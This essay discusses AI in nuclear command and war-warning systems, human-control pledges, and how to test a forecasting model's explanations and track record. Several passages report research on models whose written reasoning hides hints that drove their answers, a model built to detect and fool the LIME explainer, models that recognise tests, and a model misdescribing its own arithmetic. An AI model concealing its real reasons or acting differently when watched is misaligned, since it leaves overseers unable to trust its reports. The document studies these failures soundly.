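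How far AI has already entered nuclear command systems depends partly on what counts as AI. At a February 2025 workshop in Washington, 30 people from government, universities and think tanks broadly agreed that AI was already in parts of these systems, mainly early warning and signal processing, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). Yet in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into them.

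The workshop report partly explains the difference. It says the American systems use "classic" AI, meaning programs that follow rules people wrote, for example to merge warning data from several command centres. Engineers can understand these rules, so the objection to opacity mostly doesn't apply. The report adds that much of the American system is too old to run newer AI.

That may be changing. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were now "integral" to its mission. But in June, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses were a lower priority at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. In November, Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, still described existing early warning as semi-automated.

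### How much each proposal would exclude

The narrowest proposals reserve only the decision to launch nuclear weapons for humans. In July 2026 a meeting of Nobel laureates and other experts near Rome adopted the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), which holds that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch. Hardly anyone disagrees, and Lin knows of no serious proposal to give a computer that decision. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely ever to do so, and that the danger is that AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms races, miscalculation and speed. A ban might still reassure rivals, since the workshop's participants feared that states would assume their enemies had connected early warning to an automatic launch.

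Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, would exclude AI from more decisions. In a speech to the laureates, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), he proposed keeping warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority. He would also bar AI from selecting targets, both in war plans and in any changes to them during a nuclear war.

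A moratorium would go further and keep advanced models out of the whole command system until someone shows how to test them. The laureates come fairly close to this in calling for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. But they don't define "reckless", and every government will consider its own integration careful. A full moratorium would be clearer, though it would stop some useful work. Lin suggests that AI could predict when missile parts will fail, or recognise authorised staff by the way they walk, which would strengthen human control over the weapons.

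Some religious leaders extend the principle to starting a war, which the laureates' text does not mention. At the signing ceremony in Rome, Cardinal Baldo Reina said that decisions about "peace and war" must stay under full human control, according to ICN's *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI*. Bartonitschek reports in *Rom* that Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI rules out entrusting lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems. Both statements would cover the minister's strike, but they would still let the minister rely on an opaque forecast, because a person would make the decision.

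### What the nuclear-armed states have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control over nuclear weapons use in some form. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists no statement by Israel or North Korea.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly also voted on a resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it; six voted against, and RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, lists the other three as abstaining.

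| State | A main public commitment | UN vote |
|---|---|---|
| United States | May 2026: a human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing the president's decisions | against |
| Russia | 2026: human involvement and judgement play a decisive role | against |
| China | November 2025: humans take ultimate responsibility, and all relevant weapons stay under human control | abstained |
| United Kingdom | June 2022: human political control at all times, whatever AI the system uses | against |
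| France | August 2022, noted again in 2026: human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions | against |
| India | February 2026: nuclear decisions will remain under human control | abstained |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons | abstained |
| Israel | none listed | against |
| North Korea | none listed | against |

Four of the six governments that voted against have promised not to let machines launch missiles, so the votes don't show that these governments want that. They may prefer to word such promises themselves.

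The best-known promise dates from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise is not binding and covers only the decision itself. Two months earlier, at a summit in Seoul, China had declined to sign a statement that also covered the actions that inform the decision. Nearly 60 countries endorsed that statement, according to Computing's *China refuses to sign agreement on AI control of nuclear weapons*. Since Lima, each government has repeated the principle on its own. But in September, Kimball wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the nuclear-armed states had held no sustained discussions on applying it. In November, the Arms Control Association was still calling for agreements that would turn the principle into operational safeguards, in *AI and Nuclear Command*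 (2026).

American law contains a weaker version of this restriction. The defence act for fiscal 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The policy covers how an order is carried out, but not the information the president relies on in giving it. An earlier bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of April 2023, would have put the Pentagon's human-in-the-loop policy into law, according to *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. In May 2026 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation was urging Congress to build on a proposal by Elissa Slotkin for oversight of military AI in general.

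### When the human sees only what the system passes on

Lin imagines a fully automated chain that runs from satellite and radar data to a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader. The leader makes the final decision, so the chain satisfies a promise to keep a human in the loop. But the leader knows only what the system has reported about the attack, and so has no independent basis for rejecting the recommendation.

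The American and French promises seem to address this because they also cover "informing" the decision, though Lin finds it unclear whether such commitments extend to assessing early-warning data. Even if they do, a government could technically keep its promise by having an officer confirm each warning on a screen filled by the same software, so that the officer adds no information.

Software can also narrow the choice of response. Kimball worries that an algorithm will give commanders under pressure a menu of options that leaves out more creative solutions. Even a president who chooses freely from that menu has no control over which options the software left out.

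Even if AI were kept out of the command system, it could still influence decisions indirectly. Shanahan points out that intelligence tools, conventional weapons and language models outside the nuclear system all shape what leaders believe, and that leaders may not know AI was involved. The false report about a Chinese ship, which set off planning for an operation against another nuclear power, was an example of this indirect influence. Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. A serious ban would need at least that disclosure, which would be hard to enforce because analysts reuse one another's reports and a label can easily get lost.

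Governments haven't agreed on the terms a stronger promise would need. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds limited clarity on what states mean by "human control" or "human-in-the-loop". Russia opposes putting "meaningful human control" or "explainability" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them.

### The case for AI in early warning

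Keeping AI out has risks too, because the older systems raised false alarms. In November 1979, somebody loaded a training tape into a working American warning computer, which then reported a Soviet attack that wasn't happening. In June 1980, a faulty chip made American displays show missiles that did not exist. Better software might catch such errors, and catch them sooner. If it sorted the sensor data in one minute instead of five, a president with 20 minutes to decide would have four more minutes to call Moscow or ask for a second opinion. Lin accepts that AI could help to resolve conflicting signals faster.

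Even if one error is intolerable, it doesn't follow that opaque models should be banned. An opaque model might cause a mistaken launch, but banning it might also allow a mistaken launch that the model would have prevented. Governments with launch-on-warning policies would add that missing a real attack is intolerable too.

Lin uses the 1979 incident to argue against giving AI too large a role. A realistic training tape contains all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so an AI system that combined those data would almost certainly have concluded that the attack was real. Recognising the mistake required information from outside the tape, which officers got by checking directly with the satellite and radar stations. An AI system connected directly to the stations might have noticed that their readings didn't match the tape's, but so might a simple program that compared the two,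 and engineers could have read all of that program's code.

The extra minutes are also uncertain. Some people at the 2025 workshop thought faster analysis might push leaders to decide faster, leaving them less time in practice. Governments can also gain time without AI. Lin points out that a country without land-based missiles in silos would have less need to launch on warning, but takes no position on whether to scrap them. The laureates want states to give up launch on warning. Software that saves four minutes would be of little use to a president who could safely wait a day. But governments have kept these policies for decades, and better sensing may be easier to get than a new nuclear doctrine.

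The case for using AI is much stronger for detecting missiles than for judging intentions. Hundreds of rockets take off every year to test missiles or launch satellites, so developers can compare a detector's output with known launches. Lin lists several conditions that make AI less risky in nuclear systems, including low stakes, time for people to review the output, clear correct answers to compare it with, and the ability to carry on without the AI if it fails. A detector can meet the last two. A model that estimates whether a rival means to attack has no clear correct answers to learn from, and Lin singles out judgements of intent as poorly suited to AI.

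It would therefore make sense to restrict opaque models according to what they are used to determine. Decision-makers could use one to detect an object rising from a certain place, but not to forecast whether the rival will attack. Even the detector would need to be backed by a second, independent sensor, because no detector has ever observed hundreds of missiles rising at once.

### Whether outsiders could verify a ban

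Arms control has usually limited things that satellites can see, such as missile silos and submarines. Lin argues that limits on AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Inspectors cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it is running, and a determined government could disguise the code's purpose.

Some bans would be harder to check than others. If a ban prohibited any connection between warning software and the launch system, inspectors could in principle trace cables at a launch site, though few governments would show a rival the wiring of their nuclear forces. A ban on advanced models throughout nuclear command would cover far more equipment, since the US Air Force alone has over 100 separate nuclear command systems. If a ban prohibited AI output from influencing advisers, nobody could verify compliance from outside.

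Lin concludes that states should restrain themselves rather than count on mutual agreements. This is reasonable for early warning, because a government that keeps an unreliable model out of its own warning system is less likely to start a nuclear war by mistake, whatever its rival does. The same reasoning doesn't work for AI that finds enemy submarines, because a state that gave it up alone would lose a military advantage.

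Domestic inspectors can see much more than foreign ones. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* recommends that every nuclear-armed state hold periodic independent reviews of how its weapons might go off by accident or without authorisation, and that these reviews now cover AI. Kimball also proposes that governments report regularly to an international group of experts on the AI tools they use in nuclear command. Governments could lie in these reports, but they would at least have to write down what they think they have promised.

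### What evidence could move the line

Experiments could settle part of the dispute. Researchers could test warning crews with simulations of attacks, false alarms like the one in 1979 and the Soviet one in 1983, and faults that the software's developers had never seen. Some crews would use the present software, others an opaque model, and others a simpler improvement such as the program that compares readings. The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing AI with simpler alternatives before adopting it.

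If crews using the opaque model rejected clearly more false alarms than other crews, without dismissing more real attacks, that would be a good reason to narrow a ban and allow such models to process sensor data. A ban should probably become wider if crews who had worked with the model for a year could no longer interpret the raw readings when it failed, or if investigators traced old nuclear assessments to their sources and found unlabelled text from language models. Shanahan warns that no simulation can capture the whole command system in a real crisis, so even an excellent result would leave some doubt.

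It is hard to think of an experiment that would justify using opaque forecasts of a rival's intentions. Researchers could hire people to play the rival's leaders and test whether a model predicted their choices, but success would mostly show that the model could predict the people hired, rather than the actual leaders.

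## Whether an explanation of a prediction can itself be checked

People who want reasons before they rely on a model assume that someone can tell true reasons from plausible ones. Suppose an explanation attributes the 70% prediction to stranded wagons, and the railway specialist, knowing that the rail strike stranded them, persuades the minister to discount the warning. If the network gave the wagons little weight, the warning had little to do with the strike, and the false explanation did more harm than the number alone would have done.

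An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output. A faithful explanation can still contain bad reasons, because the model may have based its output on them. There is no list of the factors that really produced the output to compare an explanation against, so researchers usually change something in the input or inside the network and check whether the output responds as the explanation implies.

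### Crediting an output to its inputs

Attribution methods give each input a share of the credit for an output. For a photograph, the result is a heat map of the pixels that supposedly mattered. LIME does this using slightly altered copies of the data. Gradient methods use backpropagation through the trained network to calculate how much a tiny change in each input would change the output. SHAP switches inputs one at a time from ordinary values to their values in the case being explained, repeats this in many different orders, and averages the resulting change in output for each input.

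In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues published a test of heat maps, which are meant to show which parts of an image a network relies on. They replaced the learned weights of a photograph classifier with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back. A network with random weights cannot recognise anything, so a faithful map should look different. Plain gradient maps did change, but maps from a popular method called guided backpropagation looked much the same after the team had randomised the upper layers. They still traced the outline of the animal in the photograph, much as a simple edge-finding program would, and a viewer would have found them convincing.

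Alexander Binder and colleagues found in 2023 that maps of meaningless noise can score well on this test, so a good score alone doesn't show that a map is faithful. They also found that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the signal from the lower layers in place, so even a faithful map may stay partly the same.

In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that predicted rearrest from race alone when given real records. LIME, a tool for explaining predictions, tests a model on altered copies of a record. These copies look slightly unlike real records, so the model could detect them and base its answers on a harmless variable instead. LIME then reported that variable as the reason for the model's predictions. A vendor could use the same method to hide from buyers what its model relies on.

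In 2024, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for flexible models, a family of explanation methods that includes SHAP can do no better than guessing at how the output would respond if an input changed. They also found that running the model on changed inputs can work better.

### Reading a language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Since earlier text affects what comes next, the written steps can help produce the answer. But this procedure doesn't ensure that the steps mention everything that influenced the answer.

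Researchers usually test whether a model's explanation reflects what caused its answer by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, record the answer, and ask again after adding a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switches to D, the hint is the likely cause, and they check whether the written reasoning includes the hint as a reason for the answer.

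Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared models trained to reason at length with their ordinary counterparts. When a professor's opinion in the prompt changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning described its influence 59% of the time, against 7% for the ordinary DeepSeek model. But when the user asked "Are you sure?" and the answer changed, every model's reasoning almost never gave the question as the cause. Training may partly explain these omissions. When Chua and Evans had GPT-4o imitate the automated graders used to train models, it preferred reasoning that left out the hint.

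Another 2025 study, by Anthropic researchers, found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning acknowledged hints 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 25%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated that experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights. A hint in the text changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of them, depending on the model. The rate was lowest, at 35.5%, when the hint was a statement that the model had given the same answer before, and highest, at 79.4%, when the hint supposedly came from a stolen answer key.

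DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% this time, nearly double the earlier figure. Young suggests the score rose because the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the new judge accepted more as an acknowledgement. The choice of judge has a large effect. On the same 10,276 cases, one judging method gave an overall rate of 69.7% and another gave 82.6%. For one model, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. These rates are useful for comparing models under one method, but a minister can't use them to decide how far to trust a particular page of reasoning.

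The text a user sees can be much less informative than the full reasoning. Using a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. A minister who receives only the finished report, or a vendor's summary of the reasoning, could miss most of these references. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) describes a similar problem with medical questions. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini followed a wrong hint in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its cases, and the other two almost never did.

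*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gives some reason to be less pessimistic. It found that allowing models to write more raised the rate at which they mentioned hints to as much as 90% in some settings. It also found that a hint can affect an answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention it, so the text may still be useful evidence of how the model reached its answer.

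It is also harder for a model to leave a hint out of its written reasoning when the hint takes some working out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) that when a model needed written reasoning to use a hint, the reasoning almost always showed that the model was using it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) found broadly the same pattern in eleven newer models. For the ministry, this probably means that written reasoning is better at exposing a long calculation about supply lines than a simple bias, such as a tendency to agree with the boss.

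That bias can come from material a software tool retrieves as well as from what the minister types. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political leanings, either in the user's message or in emails, notes or other material retrieved by a tool. Every model's reasoning was less likely to record a decision to suit the user when the information came from a tool. It was also less likely to do so when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails instead of reading a summary. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help.

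A decision support system may search thousands of documents, including the minister's memos. If the memos show that the minister favours a hard line, the system could produce a more alarming assessment with no indication of why. An analyst could check for this by removing the memos and running the system again.

### Looking inside the network

A third approach is to examine the network's internal activity. Since single units are hard to interpret, researchers train a second program to break the activity into "features", only a few of which are active at once. They then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One feature might respond to mentions of Texas, and another to faulty computer code. Researchers can check an explanation based on these features by altering one and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

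In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that when the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". They then replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a convincing heat map, because the intervention had the effect that the explanation implied.

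The same team also found that the model's explanation of its own arithmetic was false. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the size of the sum and another to find the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

However, the method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the computation. In a smaller research model, a readable substitute for parts of the network predicted the same next word as the original about half the time. The prompts were short, yet following the model's computation on one could take a person hours. Following how a model reached a threat assessment based on hundreds of pages would be far harder.

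*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested internal tools on behaviour that nobody had planted or selected for being easy to trace. An AI investigator looked for odd responses to real users' prompts and worked out their causes by editing the prompts. In 26 of 30 attempts, one model misread what a short piece of code would do, apparently because it relied on the names "max" and "min" that the code gave to two numbers. After the investigator renamed the numbers "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30 attempts.

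Karvonen and colleagues then gave another AI model the original exchange and a proposed edit, and asked it how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs it could also use one of three tools that describe a network's internal activity. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but rarely connected them. Among the edits that had an effect, one tool's outputs explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases.

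These tools had done well in earlier tests, but in those tests researchers had trained a model to have a hidden quirk, which tends to stand out from the rest of the prompt. The new experiment excluded methods that alter the network's activity and did not test the kind of tracing Lindsey and colleagues used, so better results may be possible. For now, a ministry would be unwise to rely on internal analysis to explain a particular warning.

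### Changing one fact at a time

A ministry can also test an explanation without examining the model's internals, by changing one fact in the input, rerunning the model, and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) is a good model for such tests. Chupilkin asked GPT-4o-mini to play a national leader and score a proposed military intervention from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely invade). The five scenarios included a humanitarian intervention and a pre-emptive war. Each had seven conditions, each with two settings, for 2⁷ = 128 combinations per scenario and 640 in all. Because the model's answers vary, Chupilkin ran each combination 100 times, collecting 64,000 scores. Every setting appeared equally often with every combination of the others, so the average effect of each condition is easy to isolate.

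| Condition | Change | Average effect on score |
|---|---|---|
| Public support at home | from 25% to 65% | +25.6 |
| Probability of victory | from 30% or less to 70% or more | +22.9 |
| International condemnation | from limited to universal | −8.9 |
| The invader's military deaths | from 1,000 or fewer to 10,000 or more | −7.6 |
| Economic loss | from 2% of GDP or less to 5% or more | −6.5 |
| Civilian deaths | from 5,000 or fewer to 10,000 or more | −5.7 |
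| Window of opportunity | from stable for a year to closing soon | +1.1 |

Chupilkin asked the model only for scores, but the results show how one could check a reason. Suppose the model's output had advised against an invasion and given civilian deaths as the main reason. If that explanation were accurate, a lower death toll should raise the score considerably, and by more than a change in public opinion would. On average, a lower death toll raised the score by less than six points, while higher public support raised it by nearly 26. An official who knew this would have good grounds to doubt the explanation.

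The official should still rerun the particular scenario, because an average effect can differ from the effect in a single case. A high chance of victory added 31 points when public support was high and only 15 when it was low. The ranking of the factors may also depend on how much the experiment changed each one. Chupilkin finds it concerning that civilian deaths had the smallest effect of any cost, but the experiment only doubled them, whereas it multiplied military deaths by ten.

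The results also don't carry over well from one model to another. In the one scenario that Chupilkin repeated on other models, GPT-4o gave an average score of 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 39.1. A better chance of victory lowered Sonnet's score by 7.7 points. Chupilkin calls the results remarkably consistent across models, which seems to overstate how well they agree. All of these models are now out of date, and a ministry would have to repeat the tests with each new model.

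### Removing the troop movements from the warning

Suppose the explanation given with the minister's 70% forecast is that troops are moving near the border. The staff replace the wagon counts and radio traffic with figures from an ordinary week, leave the other inputs alone, and run the network again. If the forecast fell to 15%, the explanation would pass this test. In this invented example, it falls only to 64%, so someone suggests replacing the press coverage with an ordinary week's as well.

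| Troop movements | Press coverage | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| today's | today's | 70% |
| ordinary | today's | 64% |
| today's | ordinary | 61% |
| ordinary | ordinary | 12% |

Either the troop movements or the press coverage is enough to produce most of the warning, though after the second run the staff might have wrongly concluded that troop movements hardly matter. The explanation named one real cause but left out the other. The minister now knows that alarming newspaper stories could raise the forecast to 64% without any troop movements.

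SHAP would not have made this clear. If it treated the troop movements as one input and the press coverage as another, it would average their effects over the two possible orders:

troop movements = ½ × [(61 − 12) + (70 − 64)] = 27.5 points

press coverage = ½ × [(64 − 12) + (70 − 61)] = 30.5 points

The two shares correctly add up to the 58-point difference between 12% and 70%. But a minister who read that troop movements contributed 27.5 points would expect the forecast without them to be 42.5%, when it is actually 64%.

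The staff can't try every combination of 200 inputs, so even an unreliable explanation may help by suggesting where to start. An unfamiliar combination could give a misleading result, as it could when investigators replay an old forecast, so it would be safer to use figures from a past false alarm than to invent them. If the warning came from a language model, the staff would edit the documents it read and run each version many times. If the model predicts an attack in 70 of 100 runs, its true rate could be anywhere from about 61% to 79%, so a small difference between versions would be weak evidence that the edit had an effect.

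### When a model can recognise a test

Experiments like these assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. A model that recognises a test might follow fewer hints, explain itself more fully, or give more cautious advice than it otherwise would, and good results would then be weaker evidence of how it behaves in actual use. This problem is particularly likely with edited scenarios, because a crisis between "Country A" and "Country B" looks like an exercise.

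Some researchers now count how often a model's written reasoning shows signs of such recognition. Gema and colleagues found these signs in fewer than 5% of responses on 11 of their 15 models, and in up to 14.1% on the others. Leaving out the affected responses hardly changed the main result. But the count relies on the same written reasoning whose reliability is in doubt, and it misses any recognition that the model does not write down.

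A ministry can make test cases harder to tell apart from live ones by editing real archived cases and sending them through the same channels. It can't rule out that the system will still treat them differently, so explanations that are correct in tests may not be correct in live use. A failed test is more informative because it shows that an explanation was wrong about at least one case.

### Explanations that help people predict the model

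The dispute would be easier to settle if both sides accepted a common test, and a good candidate is whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to new cases. A person sees a case and the model's answer, then guesses its answer to a slightly different case, once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation describes what the model responds to, guesses made with it should be right more often.

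Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 language models, using other models to do the guessing. It covered 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two heart patients who differ in age. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If guesses were right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain would be 30% (0.09 / 0.30). The models' own explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%, so they contain useful information. They were least useful on moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes. A decision about war is probably more like the moral dilemmas than like predicting diabetes.

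Two other results make the case less positive than the title suggests. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every guesser got the new case wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a car and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the pedestrians, it swerved. Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer also worked nearly as well, with gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points lower. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having any sensible explanation of the answer, and relatively little from the model's special knowledge of itself. Karvonen and colleagues tested for such knowledge in another way and found none.

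Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test with people as well as models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, and Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive. Developers can also train models to do better on this test, as Hase and Potts (2026) did in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. But according to Karvonen and colleagues, a method that gained 35 percentage points on planted hints gained only two on more general questions. A vendor's good score on planted hints would therefore be weak evidence of how well its model would do on intelligence reports.

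A defence ministry could test the warning model's explanations itself. Someone who hasn't seen the explanations takes the archived inputs from 60 mornings and changes a few for each morning. Analysts then guess whether the new forecast will be above or below 50%. One group sees only the original inputs and forecast. A second group also sees the model's explanation, and a third instead sees an explanation by a colleague who knows the inputs and forecast but nothing about how the model works. If the model's explanations lead to clearly better guesses than the colleague's, they probably contain real information about the model. The ministry should also count how often the model's explanations turn a correct guess into a wrong one, because the minister may be relying on a single explanation.

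If the model's explanations do no better than the colleague's, the ministry shouldn't treat them as the model's reasons. It could still learn a lot by changing the inputs and rerunning the model. If the warning comes from an ally that shares the forecast but not the model, the ministry can't do this, and the minister would have to rely on how well such explanations had done in earlier trials.

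## Whether a track record can vouch for predictions of rare events

If the minister can't trust the model's explanations, the main evidence left is its record of past forecasts. Developers can build this record quickly if the events are frequent, as drone attacks are. A few short calculations show how long they would need for a model that forecasts invasions, which are rarer.

### How long a clean record must be

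Suppose the ministry wants evidence that its model raises a false alarm less than once a decade. The model makes one judgement a day and has never raised a false alarm. If the true chance of a false alarm on any day is p, the chance of n clean days in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest p they can't rule out comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and for a long run it is about

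p = 3/n

One false alarm a decade is one in about 3,650 days, so n has to be about 3 × 3,650 = 10,950 days, or 30 years. A single false alarm in that time would raise the requirement to about 47 years.

Even 30 years without a false alarm may be weaker evidence than it seems, because false alarms are most likely in a crisis, when troops are moving and press coverage is alarmist. If those years included only three crises, the model's true rate of false alarms in a crisis could still be as high as 63%. The rate of missed attacks is even harder to study. To show that the model misses fewer than one attack in ten, the ministry would need to see it detect about 30 attacks without missing any, and no country expects to face that many.

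### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

Now suppose the ministry somehow knows that its model is excellent. The model raises an alarm before 99% of attacks, and in only 1% of months without one. The base rate, meaning how often attacks happen before anyone considers a warning, is 1 in 1,000 months. In 100,000 such months there would be 100 attacks, with an alarm before 99 of them. There would also be 99,900 months without an attack, and 999 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

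99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

The alarm is probably false, though a minister who has heard that the model is "99% accurate" may think an attack is almost certain. The alarm should still be taken seriously, because an attack is 90 times as likely after it as before. For an alarm to mean a 70% chance of attack, false alarms would have to occur in only about one in 2,350 months without an attack. Showing that the model was this good would take nearly 590 years without a false alarm.

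The 9% depends on the base rate, which nobody knows. An adviser might say that relations with the rival have collapsed and that 1 in 20 such crises ends in an attack. At that base rate, the same alarm would mean an 84% chance of attack. But the model's 1% false alarm rate probably comes from ordinary months. If the model raises an alarm in 20% of crises that end peacefully, the chance falls to 21%. The minister needs the model's record in crises, but any record will have the fewest cases there.

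Training can distort the base rate too. Marwala's neural network for militarised disputes was trained on equal numbers of disputes and peaceful cases, although disputes were much rarer. Developers often do this to give a network enough examples of a rare event. If the warning model's developers did the same and never corrected its outputs, an output of 70% would mean only that inputs like these are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as common before an attack as in peace. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the real chance of attack would be about 0.2%. The minister's staff could discover this by asking how the developers chose the training cases, without understanding the weights.

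### Checking and scoring a stated probability

No single event can prove a 70% forecast wrong, because the forecast allows a 30% chance that the attack doesn't come. The ministry can instead check calibration by collecting the occasions on which the model gave about 70% and seeing whether an attack followed about 70% of them. To estimate the true frequency to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, it would need

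n = 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.1² ≈ 81

forecasts whose outcomes are known. If the model gives such a warning twice a year, this takes 40 years. Estimating it to within five points would take about 323 forecasts.

A scoring rule can make use of forecasts at every level, not only those near 70%. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and anyone who always gives 50% scores 0.25. Here are five invented forecasts:

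| Crisis | Forecast | Attack? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | yes | 0.09 |
| 2 | 70% | no | 0.49 |
| 3 | 20% | no | 0.04 |
| 4 | 10% | no | 0.01 |
| 5 | 5% | no | 0.0025 |

The model's average score is about 0.13. That is a little better than the 0.16 someone would have scored by giving 20% each time, knowing only that one of the five crises would end in an attack. But if the first rival had backed down, the model would have scored 0.21, and someone who gave 0% every time would have scored perfectly. Five forecasts are far too few to tell skill from luck.

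A low score is also easy to get when the event is rare. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* points out that a constant forecast at the base rate can score well. Over 1,000 months with one attack, a forecast of 0% every month scores 0.001, which looks very good. A model that gave 70% before the attack and 5% in every other month would score 0.0026, more than twice as bad. Most ministers would still prefer that model because its forecast gave them a warning.

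### Why wars are not like repeated trials

All these calculations assume that cases are independent and similar, but researchers may have far fewer independent cases than the size of their datasets suggests. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, tuned their forecasting models on about 4.4 million cases, each covering one month in one small square of Africa or the Middle East. Fewer than 0.4% of these cases, though still thousands, contained any violence. Violence in neighbouring squares often belongs to the same war, so the number of separate wars is much smaller.

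The next crisis may also differ from those in the record, for example because the rival has a new leader or has started moving its supplies by road. If the ministry replaces the model every few months, most of the record will come from earlier models.

A record from a period when nobody was trying to fool the model is also weak evidence of how well it will predict the actions of a rival who is trying to. The rival could hide its preparations, or repeat them so often that the ministry stops taking alarms seriously. In 1973, Egypt repeatedly called up troops and stood them down before it attacked under cover of an exercise. Governments may also supply false data even when they aren't trying to fool the model. Mittermaier and colleagues mention deliberate misrepresentation as one reason the economic and political figures that forecasters use vary so much in quality.

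### Warnings that change what happens

Unlike a weather forecast, a war warning can affect whether the predicted event happens. Suppose the minister responds to the 70% forecast by calling up the reserves, and the rival sends its troops home. The forecast scores badly, with a squared error of 0.49, though it may have prevented an invasion. If the rival instead takes the call-up as preparation for an attack and strikes first, the forecast scores well, though it may have caused the war.

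Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) write in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* that organisations use conflict forecasts to encourage efforts to stop escalation or, more realistically, to limit the harm it does. A warning that helps prevent a war can look like a false alarm, so a system that is better at preventing wars may have a worse raw record.

Israel had this problem in the months before the October 1973 war. That spring, it took costly precautions after warnings that Egypt might attack. Military intelligence had thought war unlikely, and no war came, so its judgement gained undeserved credit. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, later said he had meant to attack in May but postponed it. The spring warnings may have been right about his intentions at the time, but in a list of forecasts and outcomes they would count as false alarms.

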